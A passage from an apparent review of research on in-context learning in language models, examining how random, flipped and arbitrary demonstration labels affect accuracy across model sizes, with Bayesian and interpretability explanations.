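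Liu tested random labels on a task in which the model names an animal from a description such as "barks, fetches sticks". There were four possible labels and eight demonstrations. Accuracy was 78–92% when the labels were correct and balanced, and 45–73% when they were random. The average probability of the right answer fell from 0.33 to 0.23 for Pythia-1B, from 0.56 to 0.46 for Llama-3.2-1B, and from 0.82 to 0.31 for Qwen3-8B. As in the 2023 results, the model that did best with correct labels lost the most. Liu still repeats the summary that random labels barely hurt, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. However, the test was small and artificial, with 20 items and ten random draws.

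*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) covers more ordinary tasks. Eight correctly labeled demonstrations raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy across eight tasks from 69.5% to 79.3%, while systematically flipped labels lowered accuracy overall. The scores exclude any answer that didn't match a label, so the gain can't come from the model learning to answer in the right format. On a few tasks where the model did badly without demonstrations, even demonstrations with flipped labels helped somewhat.

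### What remains of the original claim

The abstract of the original paper states that correct demonstrations are "in fact not required" and that random labels barely hurt performance, consistently across 12 models. The first claim holds if it means that a model can benefit from wrongly labeled demonstrations. GPT-NeoX scored 74.5% on film reviews with no demonstrations and 84.9% with randomly labeled ones, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 19 points from demonstrations whose labels were all wrong.

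Lyu and colleagues turned this into a method for people who have no labelled data. They took sentences from a large collection of text and gave them random labels. With the sentences closest to the test input, GPT-J averaged 58.5% on six datasets, below the 61.0% it reached with no demonstrations, because it followed their random labels. They then used the sentences next to the closest ones and replaced the label words with synonyms, such as "good" for "great". The average rose to 65.8%, close to the 67.9% that GPT-J reached with real, correctly labelled examples.

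The claim of consistency doesn't hold, because random labels can lower scores by more than 30 points or not at all, depending on the model, the dataset, the scoring method and how similar the demonstrations are to the query. The experiments also can't support a general conclusion that models don't rely on the input-label mapping, since models can learn a mapping they have never seen.

The re-analyses barely address the original evidence from multiple-choice tasks, which made up ten of the 26 datasets. Yoo et al. and Kossen et al. tested only classification. Kossen et al. accept that labels may matter less for question answering, because the answer to one question is often little help in predicting the answer to the next.

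## Flipped and unrelated labels in small and large models

Flipped labels test whether the demonstrations or the model's semantic prior has more influence when the two conflict. Kossen and colleagues found that models from 2023 could follow flipped labels more often than chance but were less certain of them than of the usual labels. A few months earlier, Wei and colleagues had run the same kind of test on models of very different sizes and concluded that only large models can override the prior when the demonstrations contradict it. They called this ability "emergent", meaning that smaller models lack it.

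### The models and the prompts

Wei and colleagues used five families of models. Three came from OpenAI: GPT-3, InstructGPT, and Codex, a code-writing model. The other two were Google's PaLM, a base model in three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), and Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. The GPT-3 models seem to range from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so the researchers assumed how those models ranked by size.

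The seven tasks were sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in financial news, subjective versus objective sentences, question types, duplicate questions, hate speech, and the NLI dataset RTE. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 for a task with two labels, twice as many as Min and colleagues normally used. Each of the 100 test items per dataset had its own set of demonstrations. The prompts contained no instruction, only the words "Input" and "Output", so the model's prior was the only thing opposing the flipped labels.

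For the flipping test, the experimenters left out the question-type dataset, which has six labels. They also left out RTE for PaLM, because 32 pairs of texts didn't fit in its prompt.

### What a score below 50% means

The test items keep their true labels, so a score well below 50% is a sign that the model has learned the flipped rule. The scores also give a rough estimate of how often a model followed the flip. Let a be its accuracy with correct demonstrations, b its accuracy with flipped ones, and s the share of answers that follow the flip. If every answer is either the model's usual one or the reverse, then

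b = (1 − s) × a + s × (1 − a),

which rearranges to

s = (a − b) / (2a − 1).

The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%, so its drop was (90.3 − 22.5) / (90.3 − 9.7), or about 84%, of the drop from full reversal. The post by Wei and Zhou attributes the fall to a Codex model, code-davinci-002, instead.

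This estimate has limits, because the formula gives a share of 50% to a model that only guesses, whatever its usual accuracy. Some models, mostly small ones, also gave answers outside the label set. For example, they tried to answer a question when they should have said whether it was a duplicate. These answers lower accuracy even though they don't follow the flipped labels.

The 22.5% is also an average over six tasks, so it could come from a model that usually follows the flipped labels on every task, or from one that always follows them on most tasks and never on another. For example, a model that scored 90.3% on every task with correct labels, then reversed all its answers on five tasks and none on the sixth, would average about 23%.

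Chance can't explain the result. Random guessing on 600 items has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and 22.5% is more than 27 points below 50%.

### Flipped labels

PaLM's accuracy fell to as low as 31%, which means it followed the flipped labels about 74% of the time if its accuracy with correct labels was 90%, or about 82% of the time if it was 80%. The small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat as the proportion of flipped labels rose, and often didn't go below 50% even when every label was flipped.

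GPT-3 was in between. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing but no lower, even for the version with 175 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues describe this as removing the prior without overriding it, and they count every GPT-3 model as "small" because all of them behaved this way. That makes part of their argument circular, because they can't then use GPT-3's failure to flip as evidence that small models fail to flip.

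The largest GPT-3 model was also a poor subject for this test. Its accuracy on duplicate questions and RTE was at chance even with correct labels, so following flipped labels could not push it below chance. With correct labels, the largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored over 80% on both tasks.

The exception was a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, where accuracy fell in every model of every family as more labels were flipped, including the smallest. Wei and colleagues couldn't explain this. The models' prior associations with these labels may be weaker. Most models' training data probably contains many bad reviews beside the word "negative", but few sentences beside the word "subjective". If so, small models can follow flipped labels when their prior associations are weak.

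Kossen and colleagues reject the claim that small models don't change their predictions. On film reviews, flipped labels raised LLaMa-2-7B's entropy, their measure of uncertainty, by 0.52 out of a possible 0.69, about three times the increase in the 70-billion-parameter version. The small model would not have become so unsure if it had ignored the labels. On news topics, however, the increase was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model (0.75) than for the larger one.

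### Unrelated labels

A model may fail to follow flipped labels because it can't learn a mapping from the prompt, or because it can learn one but its prior is too strong. Unrelated labels help separate these explanations. When Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", small models lost a lot of accuracy, while most of the largest ones lost little.

The sharpest differences came from RTE and hate speech, with eight demonstrations per class.

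| Task and family | About chance | Clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| RTE, PaLM | 8B, 62B | 540B |
| RTE, Codex | code-cushman-001, code-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 |
| Hate speech, PaLM | 8B | 62B, 540B |
| Hate speech, Codex | code-cushman-001, code-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 |

On both tasks, code-davinci-002 scored over 80%. These two datasets are the most extreme cases. Even small models could beat guessing on film reviews, financial news, subjective sentences and question types. With "foo" and "bar" as the labels for film reviews, the smallest InstructGPT model, text-ada-001, scored 80% and the next smallest scored 91%.

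The jump on RTE may therefore reflect the ability to do the task more than the ability to learn new labels. Many smaller models can hardly do RTE even with its real labels. GPT-J, for example, scored 53.7%. A model that can't tell whether one text implies another can't learn that "foo" stands for entailment.

The best evidence that the labels' ordinary meaning interferes with learning comes from the InstructGPT model text-curie-001. On film reviews, it scored 94% when the labels were "foo" and "bar". With flipped labels, its score was 74 points lower, at about 20%, counting the flipped answer as correct. The model could learn which word went with which class when the words were neutral, but usually not when their ordinary meaning was the opposite. Similarly, Kossen and colleagues found that their models learned the labels "A" and "B" faster than flipped labels, but more slowly than the usual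 ones. It made no difference which letter stood for which class.

Unrelated labels leave the meaning of the input intact, so the model can still recognise a good review and only has to learn a new name for that class. To test how much this mattered, Wei and colleagues replaced words in the inputs with other words from the same prompt. When they replaced every word, even PaLM-540B and code-davinci-002 did no better than guessing on almost every task. A person would also struggle with such a prompt, so the failure isn't a flaw in the models, but it means that their success with "foo" and "bar" as labels depended on knowledge they already had.

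A test with numbers came closer to measuring whether models can learn a rule from scratch. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers, and the label depended on whether a hidden weighted sum of them was above a threshold. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points, nearly four standard deviations on 100 items. Smaller Codex models beat it by 9 points at most, which could be luck. All three PaLM models could do the task with lists of up to eight numbers, and their size made little difference.

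Changes in wording also interfered more with small models' ability to follow the mapping. When the experimenters replaced "Input" and "Output" with descriptive words such as "Review" and "Sentiment", but kept "foo" and "bar" as the labels, the smallest Codex model did worse on all three datasets tested. The largest model's performance hardly changed. Perhaps the descriptive words cued the small model to the familiar task and its usual labels.

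Small models may also have learned more narrowly. When the demonstrations came from one collection of film reviews and the test items from another, text-ada-001 fell from 80% to 54%, and to 44% when the collections were swapped, while text-curie-001 stayed at 90%.

### The effect of instruction tuning

Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning unrelated labels. At 8 billion parameters its advantage averaged 9.6 points, nearly matching the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The difference varied widely between tasks. At the 8-billion size, Flan-PaLM scored 28 points higher than PaLM on film reviews but 23 points lower on subjective sentences.

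With flipped labels, the order was reversed. No Flan-PaLM model scored below chance, even with every label flipped. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's ability to learn a mapping but strengthens its prior even more. This makes sense because instruction tuning uses natural labels. The word "positive" always means positive in that training, so a model does well by relying on the word's usual meaning, much as MetaICL could succeed in its training without comparing inputs and labels.

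The evidence for a harmful effect comes from a single pair of model families, so this result can't be extended to instruction tuning in general. The model that followed the flipped labels most closely in the paper's reported averages, text-davinci-002, is an InstructGPT model and was itself instruction-tuned, so the kind of instruction tuning may matter. The experimenters didn't compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they couldn't tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference between them.

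### Training on arbitrary symbols

Training on arbitrary labels should teach a model to use the demonstrations, if training on natural labels teaches it to rely on its prior. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* by training Flan-PaLM further on 22 classification datasets. They removed the instructions and replaced each label with a symbol drawn from about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters. Each class's symbol varied between prompts, so the model could infer a symbol's meaning only by comparing the demonstrations.

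They then tested the models on 11 new tasks, with four demonstrations per class and symbols that hadn't appeared in training. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, before and after symbol tuning. Guessing scores 42.4%.

| Model | Usual labels, with instruction | Unrelated labels, with instruction | Unrelated labels, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
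| Flan-PaLM 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

With unrelated labels, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the untuned 62-billion model, and the tuned 62-billion model slightly outperformed the untuned 540-billion model. But tuning lowered the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary prompts by 6 points. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that the training may have overwritten some of that model's prior knowledge.

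The benefit also extended to tasks with no text to classify. When models had to infer a rule from examples, such as removing the last item of a list, accuracy rose by 18 points for the smallest model and 4 for the largest.

In their flipped-label test, Wei, Hou and colleagues reversed the labels of both the demonstrations and the test items. A high score therefore means that the model followed the flipped labels, the opposite of the earlier scoring. Before symbol tuning, the Flan-PaLM models scored far below chance. Symbol tuning raised their scores by 26.5, 33.7 and 34.0 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The training had included no flipped labels, so the models must have become more likely to treat any label as an arbitrary symbol.

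But these gains only brought the average to about the level of guessing. A model that gains 34 points and ends near 50% began at roughly 16%, so it went from giving the usual answer most of the time to giving it about half the time. The tuned models did much better than chance on three datasets, including the subjective sentences, so they followed the flip on some tasks and not on others. Symbol tuning didn't make the models reliable at following flipped labels, but on average they did about as well as the original PaLM models or better, which supports the claim that it restores what instruction tuning had removed.

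### An override rate that is always zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* reports a much more extreme result for small models. Anantha Padmanaban Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks. With flipped demonstrations, the models' "semantic override rate" was exactly zero in every condition. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't learn flipped labels from a prompt.

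The zero follows from the definition. Let y be an item's true label and φ(y) the label that the flipped rule assigns to it. The rate is

P(answer = y and answer = φ(y)).

Flipping changes every label, so φ(y) never equals y, and no answer can equal both. For a positive film review, the model would have to answer both "positive" and "negative". Even a model that followed the flip perfectly would have a rate of zero. The paper's introduction describes the rate as counting predictions that are correct under the flipped rule, which would be a sensible measure, but the formula doesn't measure that.

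The paper also reports the sensible measure, under the name "prompt alignment". For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 52.6% on one set of film reviews and 51.6% on another, close to what guessing would give. With two labels, this measure equals 100% minus accuracy.

The paper's appendix gives accuracies for all eight models, so the earlier formula can be applied to them. These are the results for the first set of reviews, with eight demonstrations. The last column is calculated from the other two.

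| Model | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Share following the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 91.9 | 37.4 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5 | 47.4 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 52.1 | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 90.7 | 55.8 | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8 | 60.9 | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1 | 63.0 | 35% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 84.2 | 66.9 | 25% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7 | 81.6 | 11% |

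The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored well below 50%, so it followed the flipped labels more often than it followed its prior. It also scored 41.1% on the other set of reviews. These results contradict the paper's conclusion and don't fit the idea that only very large models can follow flipped labels. The base model followed the flipped labels more often than its instruction-tuned version on both sets, which agrees with the comparison of PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

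A score below 50% doesn't always show that a model followed the flipped labels. On a paraphrase task, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 34.8% with flipped labels, but it also did badly with correct ones, scoring 42.9%. On hate speech, several models scored about 35% with flipped labels, but some of them had scored 30% or 40% with no demonstrations. The film reviews are better evidence because nearly all the models did well on them with correct labels.

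Each prompt in this experiment included an instruction to classify the review's sentiment as POS or NEG, followed by examples with flipped labels that contradicted it. A model that kept reporting the true sentiment was therefore following the instruction. Wei and colleagues had no instruction in their prompts, so the two experiments don't measure quite the same thing.

Tasks with more than two labels support Krishna Kumar's claim better. For news topics, he rotated the four labels, as Kossen and colleagues had done. With eight demonstrations labeled this way, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label 43.9% of the time, the rotated label 20.8%, and one of the other two labels 35.3%. If its errors had been spread evenly, each of the three wrong labels would have received 18.7%. The demonstrations therefore made many of its answers wrong but hardly taught it the rotated rule. However, the model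 saw only two demonstrations per topic on average.

### More demonstrations

Eight demonstrations may be too few for a fair test, even with two labels. The base Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.4% on the first set of film reviews with two flipped demonstrations, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight. Its score was still falling fast at eight, the largest number tested.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave models of about 8 billion parameters up to 128 demonstrations. In one task, the models saw sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" rotated. In others, they learned to answer yes-or-no questions as a persona, such as a narcissist, would. Learning the rotated labels took substantially more demonstrations than learning a persona. With the personas, the models'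 answers changed little at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. When learning follows a curve like this, researchers who test with too few demonstrations could easily conclude that a model is unable to learn a task it is only slow to start learning.

This doesn't settle whether demonstrations can overcome a prior completely. Kossen and colleagues found their plateau in older models with shorter limits on prompt length. Bigelow and colleagues tracked the probability of the rotated label mainly to predict how it changes, including when they also altered the model's internal activity.

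Flipped labels can also be hard to learn when the task takes several steps. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) uses a puzzle in which the model reads a list of movements and says whether they lead back to the starting point. Models struggled severely when they had to learn from demonstrations alone that "No" meant yes and "Yes" meant no. Training on flipped examples worked significantly better, especially when the prompt also included demonstrations.

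### Newer models

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, tested Llama models of various sizes on five tasks and also found that wrong labels affected the larger ones more. They treat the wrong labels as noise, and so describe the larger models as more easily distracted. The same fall in accuracy can count as an ability or a weakness, depending on whether the person who wrote the prompt meant to reverse the labels.

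Very small models can also respond to flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) includes models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, some of them built on a different design from most language models. It reports that all the models learned the flipped labels to some extent on tasks such as hate speech detection, since their scores rose with the number of demonstrations. But the test items had flipped labels too, so scores could rise without the models learning the flipped labels. A model with 80% accuracy would start at 20% under this scoring and gain 30 points if it began guessing at random.

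Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that larger models didn't consistently follow flipped labels more often. With 32 film review demonstrations, all wrongly labelled, the formula puts the share of answers that follow the flip at about 54% for Qwen3.5-9B and 3% for Qwen3.5-27B, and at 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16% for Llama-3.1-70B. In both families, the larger model kept to the true sentiment more often. But Qwen2.5-32B followed the flip about 63% of the time.

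A likely reason for the difference from 2023 is that Qiu and colleagues' prompts asked for sentiment analysis, so the instruction conflicted with the examples. Qwen3.5-27B also followed instructions more reliably than the other models when Farajidizaji and Raina asked for the opposite sentiment. It may be able to reverse its answers but give the stated task more weight than the labels. Testing it with flipped labels and no instruction would help settle this.

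A related experiment on images found a clearer effect of model size. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on edited pictures, such as a peacock with three legs, and asked how many legs were visible. Models often answered "2", the usual number for a bird. Sixteen demonstrations with correct answers raised accuracy on such pictures by 27.2 points for a Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion parameters and by 15.1 points for one with 32 billion. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. The gains on edited pictures were smaller for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and shuffling the demonstrations' labels made little difference to small models.

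This is evidence that larger models make better use of demonstrations that go against a prior, but the conflict differs from the one created by flipped labels. These demonstrations encouraged the models to report what was in the picture, where the correct answer was visible, whereas a model that follows flipped labels has to call a good review bad.

No published study appears to have tested flipped labels on the most capable models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is Camassa and Shiller's test of contrary answers on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but most of those answers repeated a word or a type of response, which is different from learning a reversed rule for sorting inputs.

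### Whether the ability emerges with scale

Most of the comparisons used to call the ability to follow flipped labels "emergent" are between models that differ in more than size. The OpenAI models also differ in training, and code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002 may differ in ways that OpenAI never described. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the sizes of the OpenAI models are unknown. The data support the narrower claim that newer and more capable OpenAI models follow flipped labels better.

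PaLM provides much better evidence of an effect of size, at least within that family, because its three versions had the same training data and procedure. But three sizes, each several times larger than the last, are too few to tell a sudden change from a gradual one. Size also made little difference to PaLM's performance on the lists of numbers, and Wei and colleagues infer that some other factor must explain the improvement in Codex.

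Scoring by accuracy can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that, for a typical review, four models of increasing size give the flipped label probabilities of 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70. The probability rises fairly steadily, but the answer changes only once, between the second and third models. If most reviews follow this pattern, accuracy will drop from high to low at that point. A model close to such a point should have high entropy, as LLaMa-2-7B does on flipped film reviews.

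Training can also partly substitute for size. Symbol tuning improved performance with unrelated labels about as much as making the model eight or nine times larger, and an 8-billion-parameter base model from 2024 followed flipped labels on film reviews more than half the time. The amount of training text seems to have mattered less, at least over a modest range. Wei, Hou and colleagues also tested a 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM whose base model was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 780 billion. With unrelated labels and no instruction, it scored 51.0%, compared with 50.5% for the ordinary version.

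Other things being equal, larger models tend to learn a new mapping more easily, and the PaLM results are good evidence for this. But even the smallest models learned to relabel the subjective sentences to some degree, which doesn't fit the stronger claim that models can override a prior only above a certain size. How far a model follows flipped labels also depends on how strong its prior is for those words, how many demonstrations it has, how it was trained, and whether an instruction in the prompt names the usual task.

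## Why labels are sometimes ignored and sometimes copied

A model may keep its usual answers when the demonstration labels are random, reverse many of those answers when the labels are flipped, and copy a wrong label from a demonstration that closely resembles the new input. Researchers can try to explain these differences by asking what a sensible reader would infer from each set of demonstrations, or by looking inside the model for the parts that respond to labels.

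### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Pan and colleagues tried to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They measured recognition by accuracy with random labels, which offer no mapping to learn. To measure learning, they used what they call abstract labels, which are unrelated labels such as digits, letters or symbols.

They tested base models from three families on 16 classification datasets, with up to 32 demonstrations per prompt. The GPT-3 models had 350 million to 175 billion parameters, the OPT models 350 million to 66 billion, and the LLaMA models 7 billion to 65 billion.

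With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above the guessing baseline with eight demonstrations, and the smallest OPT model scored about 5 points above it. With abstract labels, such as digits, small models did about the same however many demonstrations they had, while large ones improved steeply with more. After 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with digits as with the correct ordinary labels. LLaMA-65B kept improving but still did worse with digits than with the correct labels.

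These results help explain why the early experiments on labels disagreed. A small model with few demonstrations relies on recognition whether the labels are correct or random, so it scores about the same with both. A model that can learn from correct labels scores higher with them than with random ones. Min and colleagues mostly tested small models with few demonstrations, where Pan and colleagues would also expect little difference.

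Neither measure isolates a single ability, though. Random labels can mislead a model that is able to learn from labels, so a larger model might recognise tasks better but also be misled more easily, and the two effects could cancel out and leave performance flat. The prompts with random labels also described the task in ordinary language, while those with abstract labels didn't, so small models may have done badly with digits partly because they had no description of the task.

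The two abilities can also change separately during training. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) applied the same two tests to versions of open models saved at different points in training. Accuracy with random labels and accuracy with abstract labels often moved in opposite directions from one version to the next, in some models more than half the time. Models in which the two abilities competed more strongly tended to end up worse at in-context learning, but the correlation was only −0.59, across at most 11 models.

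### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a theory of how demonstrations help, a few months before the random-label experiment. Documents in the training data have themes that persist from sentence to sentence. A biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document the text comes from. Xie and colleagues call this hidden theme a concept.

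Suppose a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". No ordinary biography jumps from one person to another like this, but every line fits the step from name to nationality. If the model infers that concept, it can answer "Polish". In symbols,

P(output | prompt) = ∫ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt) d(concept).

The model's prediction is an average of what each concept would predict, weighted by how probable the concept is given the prompt. As the demonstrations accumulate, the weight shifts towards the concept that fits them best. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. After n demonstrations, the prompt changes the weight of a rival concept relative to the true one by a factor of

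exp(n × r), where r = (1/n) × log[P(prompt | rival) / P(prompt | true concept)].

If the rival fits the demonstrations worse, r is negative and the factor shrinks towards zero. With r = −0.5, the factor is about 0.6 after one demonstration and 0.007 after ten. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's error approaches the lowest possible level as n grows, provided each demonstration adds more information about the concept than the unnatural jumps between demonstrations take away.

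The inputs, like the labels, carry some information about the task. In the theory, longer demonstrations reduce errors even when the concepts are too similar to tell apart completely. This fits the later finding that relevant inputs help a model even if their labels are random, since a set of film reviews, for example, is evidence about the task even without labels.

The proof depends on strong assumptions: that documents come from a hidden Markov model (a simple statistical process), that the language model has learned that process perfectly, and that the concept behind the prompt is one of those in the training data. Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small models trained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when they trained a model on text from a single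 concept, or tested a model on five concepts it had never seen.

Later work has loosened the assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes one result in which the error is at most log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the mixture that produces the text and τ is the length of the context. A model therefore needs a longer prompt if it has more possibilities to rule out.

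The failure on new concepts suggests that demonstrations can only help a model choose among tasks it already knows. Yet large models learned to label classes with arbitrary digits, and Kossen and colleagues' models learned to tell apart two people whose private messages they had never seen. These results contradict the theory only if a concept has to be as specific as "film reviews, with 0 for good and 1 for bad". A model could already have learned the general concept of sorting texts into two groups with arbitrary names. Pan and colleagues accept that what they call task learning may be an advanced form of task recognition in this sense.

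### A worked example with ordinary and flipped sentiment

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements of any model. Suppose a reader of film review demonstrations considers two possible tasks: ordinary sentiment, and flipped sentiment, in which good reviews are called negative. From experience, the reader thinks the ordinary task is 19 times as likely. Suppose also that each label matches the intended task with probability q, which is how reliable the reader takes the labels to be. Bayes' rule gives

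odds after reading = 19 × [q / (1 − q)]^(right labels − wrong labels),

where "right" means right under the ordinary task. At 90% reliability, each right label multiplies the odds by 9 and each wrong one divides them by 9. At 52%, the factor is only about 1.08.

| Demonstrations | Odds for the ordinary task, labels 90% reliable | Odds for the ordinary task, labels 52% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
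| 8 right, 8 wrong | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 2 wrong | 19 to 81 | about 16 to 1 |
| 16 wrong | far below 1 to a trillion | about 5 to 1 |

Eight right and eight wrong labels cancel out, so the reader keeps judging sentiment as usual. When all the labels are flipped, two are enough to change the mind of a reader who trusts them, but a reader who thinks they are nearly worthless would need 37, so sixteen are too few. Random labels can therefore be harmless even though flipped labels have an effect, because random labels favour neither task on average, while flipped labels all favour the same one.

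However, random labels split evenly only on average. With 16 demonstrations, fewer than eight labels are right in about 40% of prompts. Seven right labels and nine wrong ones have the same effect as two wrong labels alone, so random labels would do a lot of harm by making the reader who assumes 90% reliability switch to flipped sentiment in these prompts.

A more sensible reader would also use the demonstrations to judge how reliable the labels are. Suppose the reader initially thinks the labels are equally likely to be 90% reliable or random. Seven right and nine wrong labels look random, so the odds stay at about 19 to 1 in favour of the original task. Sixteen flipped labels are far too consistent to be plausibly random, so the odds become more than 600 to 1 in favour of the flipped task. This reader switches to the flipped task after five flipped labels in a row, but 16 random labels would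 mislead the reader in only about one prompt in 480.

The example also suggests why the effect of flipped labels varies so much. A weak prior would explain why even Wei and colleagues' small models partly followed flipped labels for subjective and objective sentences. If the starting odds are 2 to 1 instead of 19 to 1, nine flipped labels at 52% reliability are enough to outweigh the prior. An instruction that names the usual task would raise the starting odds and make the model less likely to follow flipped labels.

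We can choose the reliability and starting odds to make the formula fit either a model that follows labels or one that ignores them. None of this therefore proves that models do such calculations.

### When a demonstration resembles the new input

A reader who doesn't know what the task is can rely only on the demonstrations. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, argue that whether a model copies a label depends on whether it recognises the task and whether the prompt contains an example similar to the new input. They tested eight models with 1.6 to 40 billion parameters.

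Researchers looked at a model's internal activity at the label words to decide whether it had recognised a task. In a prompt that pairs France with Paris and Germany with Berlin, the activity at "Berlin" pointed most strongly to the word "capital" about halfway through one model's layers. When they replaced the city names with "foo" and "bar", that signal disappeared. The measure is rough because it uses one word to stand for the whole task.

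For tasks that the models recognised, such as sentiment or the colours of objects, the experimenters included the test input among six demonstrations and gave it a wrong label. For example, a demonstration might label a lime as gold, with lime also the test input. Accuracy fell, but the models did not always copy the wrong label. Larger models were less likely to copy it than smaller ones, and more often gave the answer they had learned in training.

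When the models did not recognise a task, such as sorting questions by type, they copied the label of the demonstration that was similar to the input. Larger models copied more on these tasks because they were better at detecting the similarity. If no demonstration was similar, models tended to repeat the first label in the prompt, whatever the input.

The reader in the worked example would behave in roughly this way. A strong expectation can outweigh one odd label, but without any expectation the closest example is the best evidence. Larger models tend to resist one wrong label among six demonstrations, which looks like a mistake. This is compatible with their being more likely to follow flipped labels, because sixteen consistently flipped labels look like a rule.

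### Late layers that copy false labels

Researchers have studied how a label gets into the answer by looking at what happens inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's information separately. Every layer adds its result to a running total, and the model's answer comes from the total after the last layer.

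Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, calculated what a model would have answered if it had stopped at an earlier layer. This method, the logit lens, converts the running total after a middle layer into word probabilities as if it were the final total. They tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets, using some prompts with only correct labels and others in which they permuted the labels, swapping them if there were two and rotating them if there were more.

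In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and permuted labels. The two accuracies then diverged sharply, at nearly the same depth for every dataset. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they diverged between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with permuted ones.

The next table gives GPT-J's average accuracy, in per cent, when the experimenters switched off parts of the model after layer 16.

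| Part switched off | Correct labels | Permuted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5 | 37.4 |
| All late layers | 64.0 | 47.7 |
| Late attention heads only | 64.5 | 47.6 |
| Late MLPs only | 65.8 | 38.0 |

Removing the late heads helped about as much as removing the late layers, so the harm from false labels seems to come through attention to the demonstrations. The effect is clearest in GPT-J. In GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers raised accuracy with permuted labels only from 45.2% to 46.1%.

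Halawi and colleagues then searched for individual heads that copy false labels, using a toy task in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. If the demonstrations label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", then when the model reaches "beet", a copying head attends to the labels after those three vegetables and makes "sport" more probable. They picked the five GPT-J heads that did this most and switched them off. On the 14 real datasets, the gap in accuracy between correct and permuted labels shrank by 38.9% on average, and accuracy with correct labels hardly changed. Switching off five random heads had little effect.

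The experimenters found these heads with a toy task, so the heads' effect on sentiment and NLI is good evidence that the same mechanism operates in many tasks. But it explains only part of the gap, most of which remained after the five heads were switched off. When only half the labels were wrong, switching them off closed about 15% of the gap.

The copying heads respond to the class of an input, so they carry information about which inputs go with which labels. Random labels destroy that information. Permuted labels make every vegetable point to the same wrong answer, whereas random labels make some vegetables point to "plant" and others to "sport", so the signals partly cancel. Consistent with this, GPT-J's accuracy after 40 demonstrations was 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, but only 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower when half the labels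 were correct.

The paper's title presents the late layers as a fault, but if a user reversed the labels on purpose, stopping before those layers would make the model ignore the demonstrations.

### Separate heads for the label set and the right label

A more recent study looked for the parts of the model behind task recognition and task learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, examined attention heads in several models of 3 to 34 billion parameters, mainly Llama-3-8B. Every word in a model's vocabulary has a direction in the model's internal space, and the further a head's output points in that direction, the more probable the word becomes. They scored each head in two ways:

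recognition score = how far the head's output points towards the label words as a group;

learning score = how much the output favours the right label over the wrong ones, divided by the recognition score.

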